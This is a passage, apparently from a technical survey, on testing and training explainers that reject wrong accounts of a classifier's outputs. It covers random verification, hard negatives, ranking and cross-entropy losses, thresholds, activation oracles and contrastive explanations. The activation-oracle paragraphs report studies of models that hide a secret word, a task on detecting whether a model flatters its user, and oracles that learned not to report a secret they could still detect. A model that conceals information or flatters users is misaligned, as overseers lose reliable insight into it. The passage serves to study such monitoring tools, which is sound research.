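Whether a candidate passes depends on which inputs the labeller chooses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with a neuron that responds only to pets and six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table shows how often four candidates match the neuron on different selections of these images.

| Candidate | All six images | Images that activate the neuron | Images where the candidate is true |
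|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| cat | 4/6 | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| pet | 6/6 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| animal | 3/6 | 3/3 | 3/6 |

A fair test of a candidate uses both images that activate the neuron and images where the candidate is true. If the labeller uses only the first kind, "animal" passes even though it is too general, while using only the second lets "dog" and "cat" pass even though they are too specific.

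Random sampling can miss an error if the inputs that reveal it are rare. Each GPT-4 explanation was scored on ten text excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and a candidate explanation "2000 and 2001". Only an excerpt containing "2001" can show that the candidate is wrong. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five random excerpts does. If the test cases were instead drawn from the phrases that the candidate covers, about half would be "2001". When Huang and colleagues tested 300 high-scoring explanations in a similar way, the neurons responded to only 64% of the cases that their explanations covered.

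The choice of dataset also matters. Piratla and colleagues ranked concepts by their importance to a scene classifier, using two photograph collections. Even when people had labelled the concepts, the ranks of the important concepts differed between the collections by an average of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. A label of "fails" should therefore come with a record of the inputs used to assign it.

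### How many inputs to test

Suppose a candidate disagrees with the classifier on a share e of inputs, and the labeller draws k test inputs independently at random. The candidate survives each test with probability 1 − e, so it survives all of them with probability

(1 − e)^k

For e = 0.05 and k = 60, this is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Sixty random inputs are therefore usually enough to catch a function that is wrong 5% of the time. A function that is wrong 0.1% of the time would have about a 94% chance of surviving 60 tests.

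The 4.6% is the chance that a bad candidate passes. The chance that a passing candidate is bad depends on the library. If the library contains 100 candidates that are each wrong on 5% of inputs, an average of four or five of them will survive 60 tests. Keeping the chance that any of them survives below 5% takes 149 tests per candidate.

A correct candidate can be labelled as failing because the concept labels are wrong. To test "striped", a person or a model has to decide whether each picture shows stripes. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder for a model to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. Suppose a concept detector's mistakes make a correct candidate's output wrong on 5% of inputs. If one mismatch is enough to reject a candidate, then by the same formula this one has only a 4.6% chance of surviving 60 tests. The labeller should check the concept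 labels on mismatched inputs before rejecting the candidate.

### The learner and the verifier

Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, combine the search for candidates with random testing. Syntax-guided synthesis means searching for a formula that fits given examples and follows a grammar, a set of rules about which formulas are allowed. Their system, pacX, works as follows:

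1. The user chooses a class, a region of inputs, a grammar, a maximum error rate ε and an acceptable risk δ of exceeding it.
2. The learner proposes a formula that is correct on every counterexample found so far.
3. The verifier draws random inputs and looks for any in the region where the formula and the classifier disagree.
4. If the verifier finds a disagreement, it sends that input to the learner as a new counterexample, and the process returns to step 2. Otherwise, pacX returns the formula.

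In round i, the verifier tests

|Tᵢ| = (1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ)

inputs, rounded up. With ε and δ both at 0.05, this gives 74 inputs in the first round, 88 in the second and 102 in the third. For a single formula chosen in advance, 59 would be enough. The number has to grow because each round gives another bad formula a chance to pass by luck. A formula with an error rate of at least ε passes round i with probability at most (1 − ε)^|Tᵢ|, which is no more than δ/2ⁱ. Adding δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on gives a total below δ, however many rounds there are.

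Neider and Ghosh first tried pacX on a decision tree that classifies animals as fish if they have fins and don't breathe. There were 16 features, but pacX found the formula "NOT breathes AND fins" in 0.42 seconds, after testing about 130 inputs on average. It was much less successful with neural networks trained on three standard datasets. It reached the 300-second time limit on all three, so none of the formulas came with a guarantee, and their accuracy was between 69% and 89%. Checking a formula was quick, and the learner used almost all of the time looking for formulas that fitted all the counterexamples.

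If the grammar allows only finitely many formulas, pacX eventually stops and returns either a formula or a report that none exists. This "none of these" outcome is strict because the learner discards a formula after a single mismatch, even if its overall error rate is well below ε. For example, a formula that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 52% chance of failing a test of 74 inputs. So pacX may report that no formula exists when the grammar contains one that is accurate enough.

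The guarantee also depends on how the verifier draws its inputs. Neider and Ghosh measure the error rate over all inputs, but errors can occur only inside the chosen region. If the region contains 10% of inputs, a formula could be wrong on almost half of the inputs in the region and still have an overall error rate below 5%. For a guarantee about the region itself, the verifier should draw its inputs from inside it.

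The rejected formulas are as useful as the accepted one for training an explainer. Each unsuccessful round produces a formula that fails and an input that shows why, which together make a negative example with evidence.

### Easy and hard negatives

A negative example is easy if almost any test shows that the candidate fails, and hard if only a few inputs do. In the zebra example, g3 ("grass") disagrees with the classifier on half of the eight possible inputs, so five random tests reveal the failure about 97% of the time. For g2 ("striped"), it takes 11 random tests to reveal the failure more than 95% of the time, because g2 disagrees on only a quarter of the inputs.

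The difference can be much larger with real photographs. If only one photograph in 1,000 shows a striped animal without four legs, it takes about 3,000 random photographs to have a 95% chance of finding one on which g2 fails, whereas one deliberately chosen picture of a striped snake would be enough. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) has a language model write such targeted tests. To check whether an internal feature really responds to reasoning, the model writes text that contains no reasoning but might activate the feature, and text that paraphrases reasoning but might not activate it.

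Making small changes to a function known to be correct can produce hard negatives. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) lists every possible single edit to 400 programs that solve visual puzzles. For g1 ("striped AND four-legged"), such edits could include deleting a condition to get "striped" or replacing one to get "striped AND grass". Both agree with the classifier on six of the eight inputs. But changing AND to OR gives g4, which agrees on only four, so a small edit doesn't always produce a hard negative.

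The library should include both types. An explainer trained only on failures like "grass" could learn to reject any candidate that mentions an irrelevant feature, and it would then accept "striped". Some training losses give hard negatives extra weight, which makes mistakes in their labels more harmful to training.

### Different wording, same function

A small edit may change how a function is written without changing its output. For example, "NOT (not striped OR not four-legged)" returns the same output as g1 for every input. If the labeller marks every edited function as wrong, the explainer will learn to reject a correct one.

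Two functions can also be equivalent in one region and different elsewhere. In the fish example, "fins" is wrong when the region includes all animals, because some animals with fins breathe. But among animals that don't breathe, "fins" is equivalent to "NOT breathes AND fins", and pacX correctly returns "fins" when the user asks only about those animals. The label therefore has to specify the region as well as the function.

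The safest approach is to compare functions by their outputs. With three yes/no features, checking all eight inputs shows whether two formulas are equivalent. For larger problems, the labeller can apply rules of logic to remove some duplicates, as La Rosa and Gilpin do, or compare outputs on a large sample. Functions that match on the whole sample should share a label until someone finds an input that separates them.

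Results from Hayes and colleagues suggest that labelling every function written to explain another classifier as failing for this one would produce many false negatives. For 95.8% of the attention heads in GPT-2, the program that fitted best was not the one the language model had written for that head.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a translation of a function is equivalent to the original. In the traffic-light example, Paçacı and colleagues obtained a program that correctly outputs "stop" when a red light is less than 60 metres away and "go" otherwise. Their English translation swaps the two outputs. Testing the program would not reveal this error, so the labeller also needs to test the version that users will read.

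## Training an explainer to reject functions

Once the library has labels, training an explainer is ordinary supervised learning. Each training example is a triple (x, y, g), where x is an input, y is the classifier's output for x, and g is a candidate function. The label t is 1 if g accounts for the output and 0 if it doesn't. The explainer gives each triple a score s, and training adjusts the explainer's weights to raise s when t is 1 and lower it when t is 0.

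Nobody seems to have published an explainer trained on triples of this kind, and several of the most similar systems learn about pictures or the world rather than about a classifier.

### What the explainer needs to see

The input belongs in the triple because the same function can account for one output and fail to account for another. The function "striped" fails on the zebra picture, since removing the four legs changes the classifier's output but not the function's. For a picture of a horse in a field, with four legs and grass but no stripes, the classifier and the function both return "no". Adding stripes changes both answers to "yes", while removing the four legs or the grass leaves both at "no". "Striped" agrees with the classifier on all four of these inputs, so it is a good account of why the classifier doesn't output "zebra" for the horse. If the labels are based on nearby inputs,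 "striped" should get a 0 for the zebra and a 1 for the horse.

If the labeller judges each function over all inputs instead, the label no longer depends on the particular input x. An explainer trained on one classifier could then get every training example right by memorising which functions are bad. Testing it on new inputs wouldn't reveal this, so the test set also needs functions that are not equivalent to any in the training set.

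The triple also contains little about the classifier, just one output. An explainer for a single classifier can learn the rest from the labels, but its verdicts may be wrong once the bank retrains its loan model. An explainer for several classifiers needs more information about each one, such as its outputs on test inputs, its internal activations or its weights.

### Two losses

A loss is a number that measures how far the explainer's scores are from what the labels require, and training reduces it. Binary cross-entropy treats each candidate separately. It converts the score into a probability p that the candidate is good, and then penalises probability on the wrong side:

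p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

loss = −[ t ln p + (1 − t) ln(1 − p) ]

A margin ranking loss compares a good candidate with a bad one. It is zero once the good one is ahead by at least a margin m:

loss = max(0, m − s(good) + s(bad))

The table applies both to the zebra picture, using made-up scores from a half-trained explainer and a margin of 1.

| Candidate | Label | Score s | Probability p | Cross-entropy | Ranking loss against g1 |
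|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1: striped AND four-legged | 1 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | |
| g2: striped | 0 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 1.62 | 0.2 |
| g3: grass | 0 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| g4: striped OR four-legged | 0 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 |

For g2, the hard negative, the ranking loss is 1 − 2.2 + 1.4 = 0.2, because g1 leads by only 0.8. The other two wrong functions are far enough behind to add nothing. Cross-entropy still counts them, but g2 makes up about 69% of the total of 2.34.

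### A ranking has no cut-off

The ranking loss depends only on the differences between scores. If we add 5 to all four scores, the loss stays at 0.2, even though every function now has a positive score, including "grass" at 2.8. The same change raises the total cross-entropy from 2.3 to 13.9, because the three wrong functions now have probabilities above 0.9.

If g1 is missing from the library, "striped" ranks first. The ranking loss provides no training signal in this case because there is no good candidate to pair with the bad ones. Cross-entropy still provides one, because three labels of 0 are valid training data. If both candidates in each pair come from the same input, the ranking loss also doesn't keep scores for different pictures on the same scale, so a cut-off that works for the zebra might not work for the horse.

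To reject functions, the explainer needs a threshold, which should be set using examples not used in training. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest two ways to set one for their rejector of feature attributions. The threshold can produce a fixed rejection rate, for example one that matches how many cases people have time to handle, or it can reject the same share of explanations as were bad in the training set. Both methods fix the share of explanations to reject in advance, so they will reject too few if the next batch of candidates is worse.

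The threshold can also be based on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong function is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, accepting has the lower expected loss when 5(1 − p) is less than p, which means p is above 5/6, or about 0.83. With this threshold, the explainer accepts g1 and rejects g2 in the table, while with a threshold of 0.5 it would accept both.

This calculation relies on p being right, and p depends on the mix of candidates in the training set. One in four of the zebra candidates is good. If the explainer later screens a language model's candidates, only one in 100 of them might be good. Assuming good and bad functions otherwise look the same as before, a predicted probability of 0.90 would then be too high. Its odds of 9 to 1 should be divided by 33, which gives a correct probability of about 0.21.

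### Critics of sentences about pictures

*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) used the ranking loss to filter explanations for a bird classifier. One network generated the explanations, for example that a bird is a cardinal because it has a red beak and a black face. This network had learned what cardinals usually look like, so its explanations sometimes included features that weren't in the photograph. A second network, the "phrase-critic", scored each explanation by how well it fit the photograph.

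A separate model, trained on other photographs, first finds the part of the picture that best fits each phrase and scores the match. Scores for different phrases can't be compared directly. A correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye", because a belly is less well defined. The phrase-critic takes the phrases, image regions and matching scores together as input and gives the whole sentence one score.

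Hendricks and colleagues made negative examples by taking a true sentence and changing some of its attributes, such as "red head" to "black head". They had first considered using sentences written about other images, but many of these were too obviously wrong to be useful or happened to be true. They used ten negatives for each image and trained with the ranking loss, with a margin of 1. The method assumes that the changed sentence is false, which is reasonable for the colour of a head. But in another of their examples "yellow belly" becomes "yellow beak", and a bird can have both.

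To explain a new picture, the system samples 100 sentences, discards those that aren't fluent and picks the one with the highest critic score. Raters checked the results for 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was correct in 60–62% of the chosen sentences (the paper's text and table differ slightly), compared with 51–52% when the system chose by fluency alone. The system sets no minimum critic score, so it returns the highest-scoring sentence even when that score is low.

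The phrase-critic can reject sentences when trained to do so. The FOIL dataset pairs picture captions with copies that contain exactly one error. Hendricks and colleagues trained the critic for this task with a binary classification loss, and it judged 87% of the captions correctly, against 64% for the best earlier model. To find the wrong word, they removed each word in turn and chose the one whose removal raised the score most. This located the error 74% of the time, against 40% for the next best method. In one case, a caption with the word "boat" scored 0.25, and the same caption with "train" instead scored 0.71. Rejecting a caption and identifying the word responsible is close in form to giving a function-level why-not explanation.

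The critic isn't a why-not explainer, though, because it was trained to check phrases against pictures, not against the classifier's behaviour. It should accept "red beak" for a photograph of a cardinal with a red beak, even if the classifier ignores beaks. Hendricks and colleagues call their explanations "rationalizations", as opposed to descriptions of what happens inside the network. A why-not explainer needs labels that record whether g accounts for the prediction y, but theirs record whether g is true of the image x. One could get the needed labels by recolouring the beak and running the classifier again, and then train the same critic on them.

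Datasets of refutations in ordinary language have the same limitation. *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021) describes ECQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with human-written reasons for the correct answer and against each wrong one. A model can learn from these reasons how to argue that an answer is false. But the reasons are facts about the world, and a model may have avoided a wrong answer for some other reason, such as its position in the list.

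### Running each candidate on known cases

An explainer that can run candidate functions doesn't have to learn what bad ones look like. In *Explanatory Learning*, Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022) built such a system for a puzzle game called Odeen. A hidden rule, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid", divides rows of coloured shapes into those that fit and those that don't. The player sees 32 rows already sorted correctly and has to sort 1,176 new ones.

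A Critical Rationalist Network consists of two separately trained networks. The conjecture generator reads the 32 rows and writes candidate rules. The interpreter reads one rule and one row, and predicts whether the row fits the rule. The system generates 300 candidates, checks each against the 32 rows with the interpreter, and keeps the one with the most matches. It can't adjust a candidate slightly to fit a new row, only keep or drop it. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's critical rationalism, in which knowledge starts from conjectures and data serve to criticise them.

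Norelli and colleagues trained the networks on 1,438 rules and tested them on 1,132 new games, none of which used a rule equivalent to one in training. The Critical Rationalist Network found the right rule in 880 of the games, or 78%. A network of similar size that sorted the new rows directly and also produced a rule found the right one in 22.5%. The training rules included the phrases "exactly one", "at least two" and "at most two", but never "exactly two". The Critical Rationalist Network still solved 40% of the games that used "exactly two", compared with 4% for the other network.

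In this form the system ranks the candidates, so it always returns a rule. A stricter version keeps only the candidates that match all 32 rows and answers "unknown" if none do. It found the right rule in 861 games and answered "unknown" in the other 271. Compared with ranking, it lost 19 correct answers but avoided all 252 wrong ones, which is a very good tradeoff if wrong explanations are harmful.

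The strict version needs a very accurate interpreter. In this test, the interpreter made essentially no mistakes when it had the correct rule, but when trained on only 500 rules, it was about 92.4% accurate. If its mistakes were independent, a correct rule would pass all 32 checks only about 8% of the time (0.924^32), and the system would answer "unknown" to almost everything.

A learned interpreter also tolerates more flaws in a rule's wording than a hand-written one. It can interpret "at least one pointing up", which lacks the word "pyramid", because only pyramids point in Odeen. This tolerance helped the system find more rules, but it is risky for an audit. The interpreter also handled a contradictory rule containing the words "at least one two pyramid" by ignoring the "one", so the rule that passed the test was not the rule as written. Running candidates exactly is safer when they are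 already formulas or programs.

The networks in this system learned about a toy world and a language for describing it, not about a classifier. The check would work unchanged on a classifier, because it needs only inputs with yes/no answers, which a classifier can supply. But the results might be worse. Norelli and colleagues guarantee that the language contains the right rule and that the 32 rows eliminate every other rule. With a real classifier, several wrong rules could pass the check, or the language might have no rule that fits.

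### Learning from the classifier's behaviour

Other explainers take their training signal from the model they explain. The one in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (2019) is a second network that learns to reproduce an image classifier's score as a sum of preset visual concepts, such as parts of an animal. The weights α differ from image to image:

score(x) ≈ α₁(x)c₁(x) + α₂(x)c₂(x) + … 

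Here cᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i appears in the image. Since the target is the classifier's score, this explainer does learn about the classifier, but it rejects nothing. A concept that contributes little gets a small term in the sum, and the user has to decide what that means.

A good fit doesn't show that the concepts are right either. If the classifier's zebra score is 0.9 and the grass detector returns 0.6, a weight of 1.5 on "grass" reproduces the score exactly. If the weights can change for every image, some weight on "grass" will reproduce the score for any picture with some grass in it, so something other than the fit has to restrict the weights.

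Later work loosened the requirement for preset concepts. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* uses a small set of functions learned from the network's hidden layers, and explains an output by the few that are active together. The method encourages the functions to be few and different from each other. But someone still has to work out what each function means, and the method leaves inactive functions out of the explanation without testing whether they could have accounted for the output.

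In *Explanations for Neural Networks by Neural Networks*, Marton, Lüdtke and Bartelt (2022) train an interpretation network that takes another network's weights as input and outputs a simple function, such as a polynomial, that approximates it. The interpretation network is trained in advance for a whole family of networks, so it can explain a new one in a single pass. This method does learn about the classifier, and anyone can run the resulting function. However, it has no way to assess a function that someone else proposes. An auditor could compare a proposed rule with the polynomial, but any error in the polynomial would then count against the rule.

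Since then, much of the research has moved to language models, which can explain in words. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, train models to explain their own classifications. For example, a model labels "I hate waking up early" as negative and then names the word that mattered most. To get the training answer, the researchers blank out each word in turn and measure how much the probability of the original output falls:

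influence of w = p(output | text) − p(output | text without w)

The word with the largest fall becomes the correct answer. An explanation passes the test if blanking out the word it names changes the model's output.

For the larger of two models, training raised the pass rate on a set of tweets from 14% to 26%. The pass rate for editing one word to change the output rose from 30% to 60%. Training the model on the correct classes instead of explanations brought no such gain. However, when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, training on explanations lowered the pass rate for one-word edits from 24% to 19%.

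Like a ranking, the labels always put one word on top, even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. In a sample of 1,000 tweets, only 30% of the constructed answers for the larger model passed the test. So the model mostly learned to name the most influential word, which is often not enough to account for the output. The same calculations show which words failed, but Doi and colleagues didn't train on those. A question such as "would the answer change without 'early'?", with "no" as the correct answer, would provide a negative example without further calculation.

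Training a model to explain itself can also change how it classifies. After training on explanations of this kind, the larger model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic fell from 82% to 60%, so the explanations were about a noticeably different classifier. Li, Guo and colleagues avoid this by keeping the target model fixed and training separate explainers.

### Learning to reject explanations that people dislike

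Of these systems, the rejector of Stradiotti and colleagues comes closest to making the judgements a why-not explainer needs. It takes a list of attribution scores, along with measures of how faithful and stable the list is. In tests on standard datasets, a list counts as good only if it is faithful, stable and plausible. The labeller marks the least faithful 10% and the least stable 10% of lists as bad, and judges plausibility by comparing the scores with clinical guidelines, fairness rules or other expectations about which features should matter.

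AUROC measures the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. The rejector's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.99 on five datasets, and it beat every alternative on each one. Methods based on the classifier's confidence or on how unusual the input is did much worse, so they are poor substitutes for judging the explanation.

The researchers also collected human ratings for 1,050 explanations of a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a shot in football. Five people rated each explanation on a five-point scale, and those with an average below 3 were labelled bad. With these labels, the rejector's AUROC was 0.64, against 0.53 for the best alternative. The rejector is better than chance, but given one good and one bad explanation, it still ranks the bad one higher more than a third of the time.

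A more serious problem for a why-not explainer is that the labels measure whether an explanation is plausible, rather than whether it is faithful to the model. Suppose a lending model relies on a feature that fairness rules say it should ignore. A faithful explanation will give that feature a high score, so it will seem implausible and be labeled "bad". That label makes sense in a system meant to withhold dubious predictions, but it would teach a why-not explainer to reject the true account of a biased model. The human ratings have the same problem, because football fans can judge whether an explanation is sensible but can't see what the model computes. Training labels for a why-not explainer should come from tests on the classifier, and ratings of plausibility are best kept separate.

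### Reading the classifier's activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers that it computes as it processes a text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert these numbers into the oracle at placeholder words in its prompt. If h is the oracle's own internal vector at a placeholder and v is the vector from the other model, the new vector is

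h′ = h + |h| v/|v|

The division keeps the direction of v but gives v the length of h, so activations from different layers have similar strengths. A plain-language question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", follows the placeholders.

The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model received, some are yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, and the rest require the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models whose outputs hint at a secret word but never include it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading a model's internals.

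This format would suit a why-not explainer well, because the oracle receives a proposed statement and the target's activations, and can answer "no". But the yes/no labels describe the target's input text. For a cheerful review, the correct answer about sentiment is "yes" whether or not the target uses the sentiment. An oracle trained this way learns what information the target's activations contain, and a classifier's activations could contain information about stripes even if its output never depends on that information.

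More recent training sets also lack proposed explanations that turn out to be wrong. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), for example, uses an oracle trained on tasks about facts about users, the surrounding text, the model's responses and the next step in its reasoning. To turn an oracle into a why-not explainer, one would replace the question about sentiment with one like "Does 'the review contains the word great' account for the output?" and get the answer by deleting the word and rerunning the target. Li, Guo and colleagues already make labels this way by deleting hints.

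An oracle may also reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, ignoring whatever else the activations encode. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) tests for this by giving the oracle activations from identical words in different contexts and checking whether its answers differ. A similar test for a why-not explainer would keep the input, output and candidate function the same but swap in activations from a classifier with a different rule. If the verdict stays the same when it should change, the explainer isn't using the activations.

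Bauer and colleagues also found an oracle that ranked answers well but had a bad threshold. On a task about whether a model was flattering the user, it answered "no" so often that its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Yet its AUROC was 0.83, because it tended to give "yes" a higher score when "yes" was correct. An explainer with this bias would reject nearly every bad function, but it would reject the good ones too. Moving the threshold would fix much of the problem without further training.

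Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this with four oracles on the secret-word task, and one rated its confidence 100 out of 100 almost every time. Giving the oracle a list of 20 possible words and comparing the probabilities it assigned to them worked much better. This raised one oracle's accuracy from 22% to 59%, and for all four, at least 90% of the more confident half of the answers were correct.

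This is a strong argument for supplying candidates, as long as the right one is on the list. The method divides 100% among the listed words, so it cannot reject all of them, and the shares can be misleading. Converted into shares in the same way, the zebra scores give "striped AND four-legged" 65% and "striped" 29%. If the correct function, "striped AND four-legged", is missing, the share for "striped" rises to 84%, although its score is unchanged. With cross-entropy, the probability of "striped" would be 0.80 in both cases. That is also too high, but further training on negative examples can lower it.

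When no list is available, repeated sampling is a rough way to decide when to abstain. Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Of the answers they kept, 94% were correct, compared with 47% without the filter, but they kept only 19% of cases. Agreement only indicates confidence, and an explainer that has learned the wrong thing will give the same wrong answer consistently.

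In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle trained on the model under investigation can learn not to report that model's secret. They compared oracles on models that give hints about a hidden word. An oracle trained on the original model, before it had any secret, recovered the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with a different secret recovered it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. The word was still detectable inside these oracles, but they had learned not to report it.

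A likely reason is that the secret was present throughout training and never helped distinguish one correct answer from another. An explainer could develop the same blind spot if it trained on a single loan model that always uses income. Its training set should therefore include classifiers that use income and others that don't, so the same candidate about income is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

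## Explaining why another class was not predicted

Rejecting "grass" as an explanation for the zebra picture doesn't explain why the picture wasn't classified as a horse. Suppose the zebra classifier also outputs "horse" if the animal has four legs but no stripes, and "other" if it doesn't have four legs. Both "zebra" and "horse" require four legs, so four legs can't explain why the classifier chose one over the other, and the explanation must be the stripes.

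With a real network, the difference between the two classes has to come from another source. Researchers have looked for it in descriptions of the foil, features that the input lacks, attribution scores for both classes, and the network's geometry.

### Saying what the picture lacks

The team that built the phrase-critic, which scores how well a sentence fits a photograph, also used it to answer class-level questions about birds. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, start with a picture and a foil and proceed in three steps:

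1. A model that writes explanations describes pictures of the foil class, and a set of grammar rules extracts noun phrases such as "black wings". These phrases are the candidate evidence.
2. An evidence checker scores each phrase against the user's picture. The system selects the phrase with the lowest score.
3. Another set of rules negates that phrase and puts it in a sentence, such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings."

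The second step rejects a function that is typical of the foil but does not apply to the picture, so rejecting it also answers why the classifier didn't predict the foil, as in the spider and beetle example. If the picture shows a horse and the question is "why not zebra?", the candidates might be "four legs" and "stripes", and a good checker would give "stripes" the lower score.

A missing feature can separate two classes when the visible features don't. One ordinary explanation described a Blue Winged Warbler as a yellow bird with a black wing and a pointed black beak, but that description also fits the Common Yellowthroat. The contrastive explanation added that the bird lacks the Common Yellowthroat's black face.

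Hendricks and colleagues tested the system with foils that were hard to tell apart from the birds in the pictures. For each picture, they found the most similar picture of another species, as measured by a network's internal features, and used that species as the foil. They then counted how often people's descriptions of the bird included the supposedly missing phrase. This happened 16.3% of the time for candidate phrases picked at random, 9.0% for phrases picked by a classifier trained to match phrases to pictures, and 7.4% for phrases picked by the phrase-critic. The real error rates may be higher, since people don't mention every feature they can see.

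A second test used a model that predicts the species from the text of an explanation. Its accuracy was 54.4% with ordinary explanations. Adding the selected phrase as if it described the bird should lower that accuracy if the phrase is typical of the foil and absent from the bird. Accuracy fell to 36.6% with the phrase-critic's choices and to 39.5% with random ones, so most of the drop came from mentioning any feature of the foil rather than from the phrase-critic's selection.

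In the phrase-critic paper, Hendricks and colleagues also ask why a Crested Auklet is not a Red Faced Cormorant. Both "black bird" and "long flat bill" are candidates, and the critic gives "long flat bill" a lower score, so the answer is that the bird doesn't have a long flat bill. But this method also ranks candidates without a cut-off, so if the picture matched every candidate, the system would still negate one and produce a false sentence.

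A more basic problem is that nothing in the pipeline tests the classifier, which is also true of the phrase-critic's other explanations. Hendricks and colleagues considered changing the input and watching the output, but found it difficult to recolour a wing in a natural photograph. Image-editing models like those SAIA uses now make this much easier. If someone edits the photograph to give the bird black wings and the classifier still doesn't output "Scarlet Tanager", the missing black wings were not enough to explain its prediction.

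### Features whose absence matters

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduces the Contrastive Explanations Method, which tests the classifier and divides an explanation into two parts. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough to produce the same class. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of absent features that would change the class if added. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but probably has flu if chills and sputum are absent, so chills and sputum are the pertinent negatives.

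To find a pertinent negative for an input x₀, the method searches for an addition δ that minimises

c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

where

f(δ) = max( score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ )

and the classifier computes both scores on x₀ + δ.

The first term rewards a change of class. Suppose a network recognises a handwritten 3, giving "3" a score of 8 and "5" a score of 6, so f is 2. Adding a short horizontal line at the top changes the scores to 7 and 9, a difference of −2. If κ is 1, f stops falling at −1, so the search gains nothing by making the digit a more convincing 5.

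The next two terms keep the addition small. ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and penalising it pushes most of them to exactly zero. ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of their squares, so it penalises large changes most. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress typical inputs and reconstruct them. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the addition has made the input unrealistic. The constants c, β and γ set the balance between the terms. Dhurandhar and colleagues search for 1,000 steps with each of nine values of c, multiplying c by ten whenever the class hasn't changed.

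For pertinent positives, δ is part of the existing input instead of an addition to it. The search keeps the penalties on size and realism but reverses the two scores in f, so the retained part must produce the original class.

In the three-class example, the pertinent negative for a horse is its missing stripes. But the method cannot explain why the zebra picture was not classified as a horse. The picture already has all three features, and turning it into a horse requires removing the stripes, while pertinent negatives only cover features that could be added.

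The user doesn't choose the foil either, because the search goes to whichever other class is easiest to reach. In one experiment, a network sorted invoices into low, medium and high risk. For one medium-risk invoice, the method found that the vendor's absence from lists of forbidden parties kept the risk from being high. Someone who wanted to know why the risk wasn't low would need a different answer. Replacing the highest other score in f with the score of a named foil would be simple, as long as another condition stops a third class from scoring highest.

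Experts reviewed explanations for 45 invoices and accepted about 95% of the pertinent negatives and 90% of the pertinent positives, which shows that the explanations were plausible. Adding the pertinent negatives changed the network's output every time, but this is limited evidence that the explanations were faithful, because the search selects additions that change the output.

### Replacing pixels with attributes

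Adding a feature is easy to define for white digits on a black background, because black pixels are empty. In a colour photograph, the background can be any colour, and brightening some pixels may not add anything a person would recognise. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) therefore define addition in terms of attributes such as makeup or grey hair. Each attribute has a monotonic function gᵢ, whose value rises as the attribute becomes more visible.

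A generative model D, trained to produce realistic pictures, turns a list of numbers z into an image x. If z₀ is the list for the original picture x₀, the search minimises

γ Σᵢ max(gᵢ(x₀) − gᵢ(x), 0) + β Σᵢ |gᵢ(x)| − c · min(m(x), κ) + η‖x₀ − x‖₂² + ν‖z₀ − z‖₂²

where m(x) is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. The first term penalises any attribute that becomes weaker, so the search should only add. The second keeps the number of attributes low, and the third rewards a change of class up to the margin κ. The last two keep the new picture close to the original, both in its pixels and in the numbers that generate it.

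Luss and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities. The classifier had eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not smiling. They used 11 attributes and left out the ones that define the classes, since those would only restate the prediction. A separate small network detected each attribute.

Some of the answers are sensible. The classifier would count an older man who isn't smiling as smiling if he had higher cheekbones, which do rise when people smile. Others are harder to use. The method turned a young smiling man into an old smiling woman by adding brown hair, makeup and a fringe, so the answer mixed up age and sex. With a stronger penalty on the number of attributes, the method added only one to the same face and the new class was a young man who wasn't smiling, so the search settings affected both the explanation and the foil.

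The rule against removing attributes is also only a penalty, so the search can break it. In one example, the search turned a woman into a man partly by removing her fringe. This makes the method more flexible, but the user can't assume that every change is an addition.

The attribute names are only as reliable as the detectors behind them. On 1,000 test pictures, the detectors' accuracy ranged from 93.5% for grey hair to 63.7% for an oval face. Yet "oval face" appears in the explanations for two of the paper's five main examples. A user who reads that a face would need to be more oval is relying on the least accurate detector.

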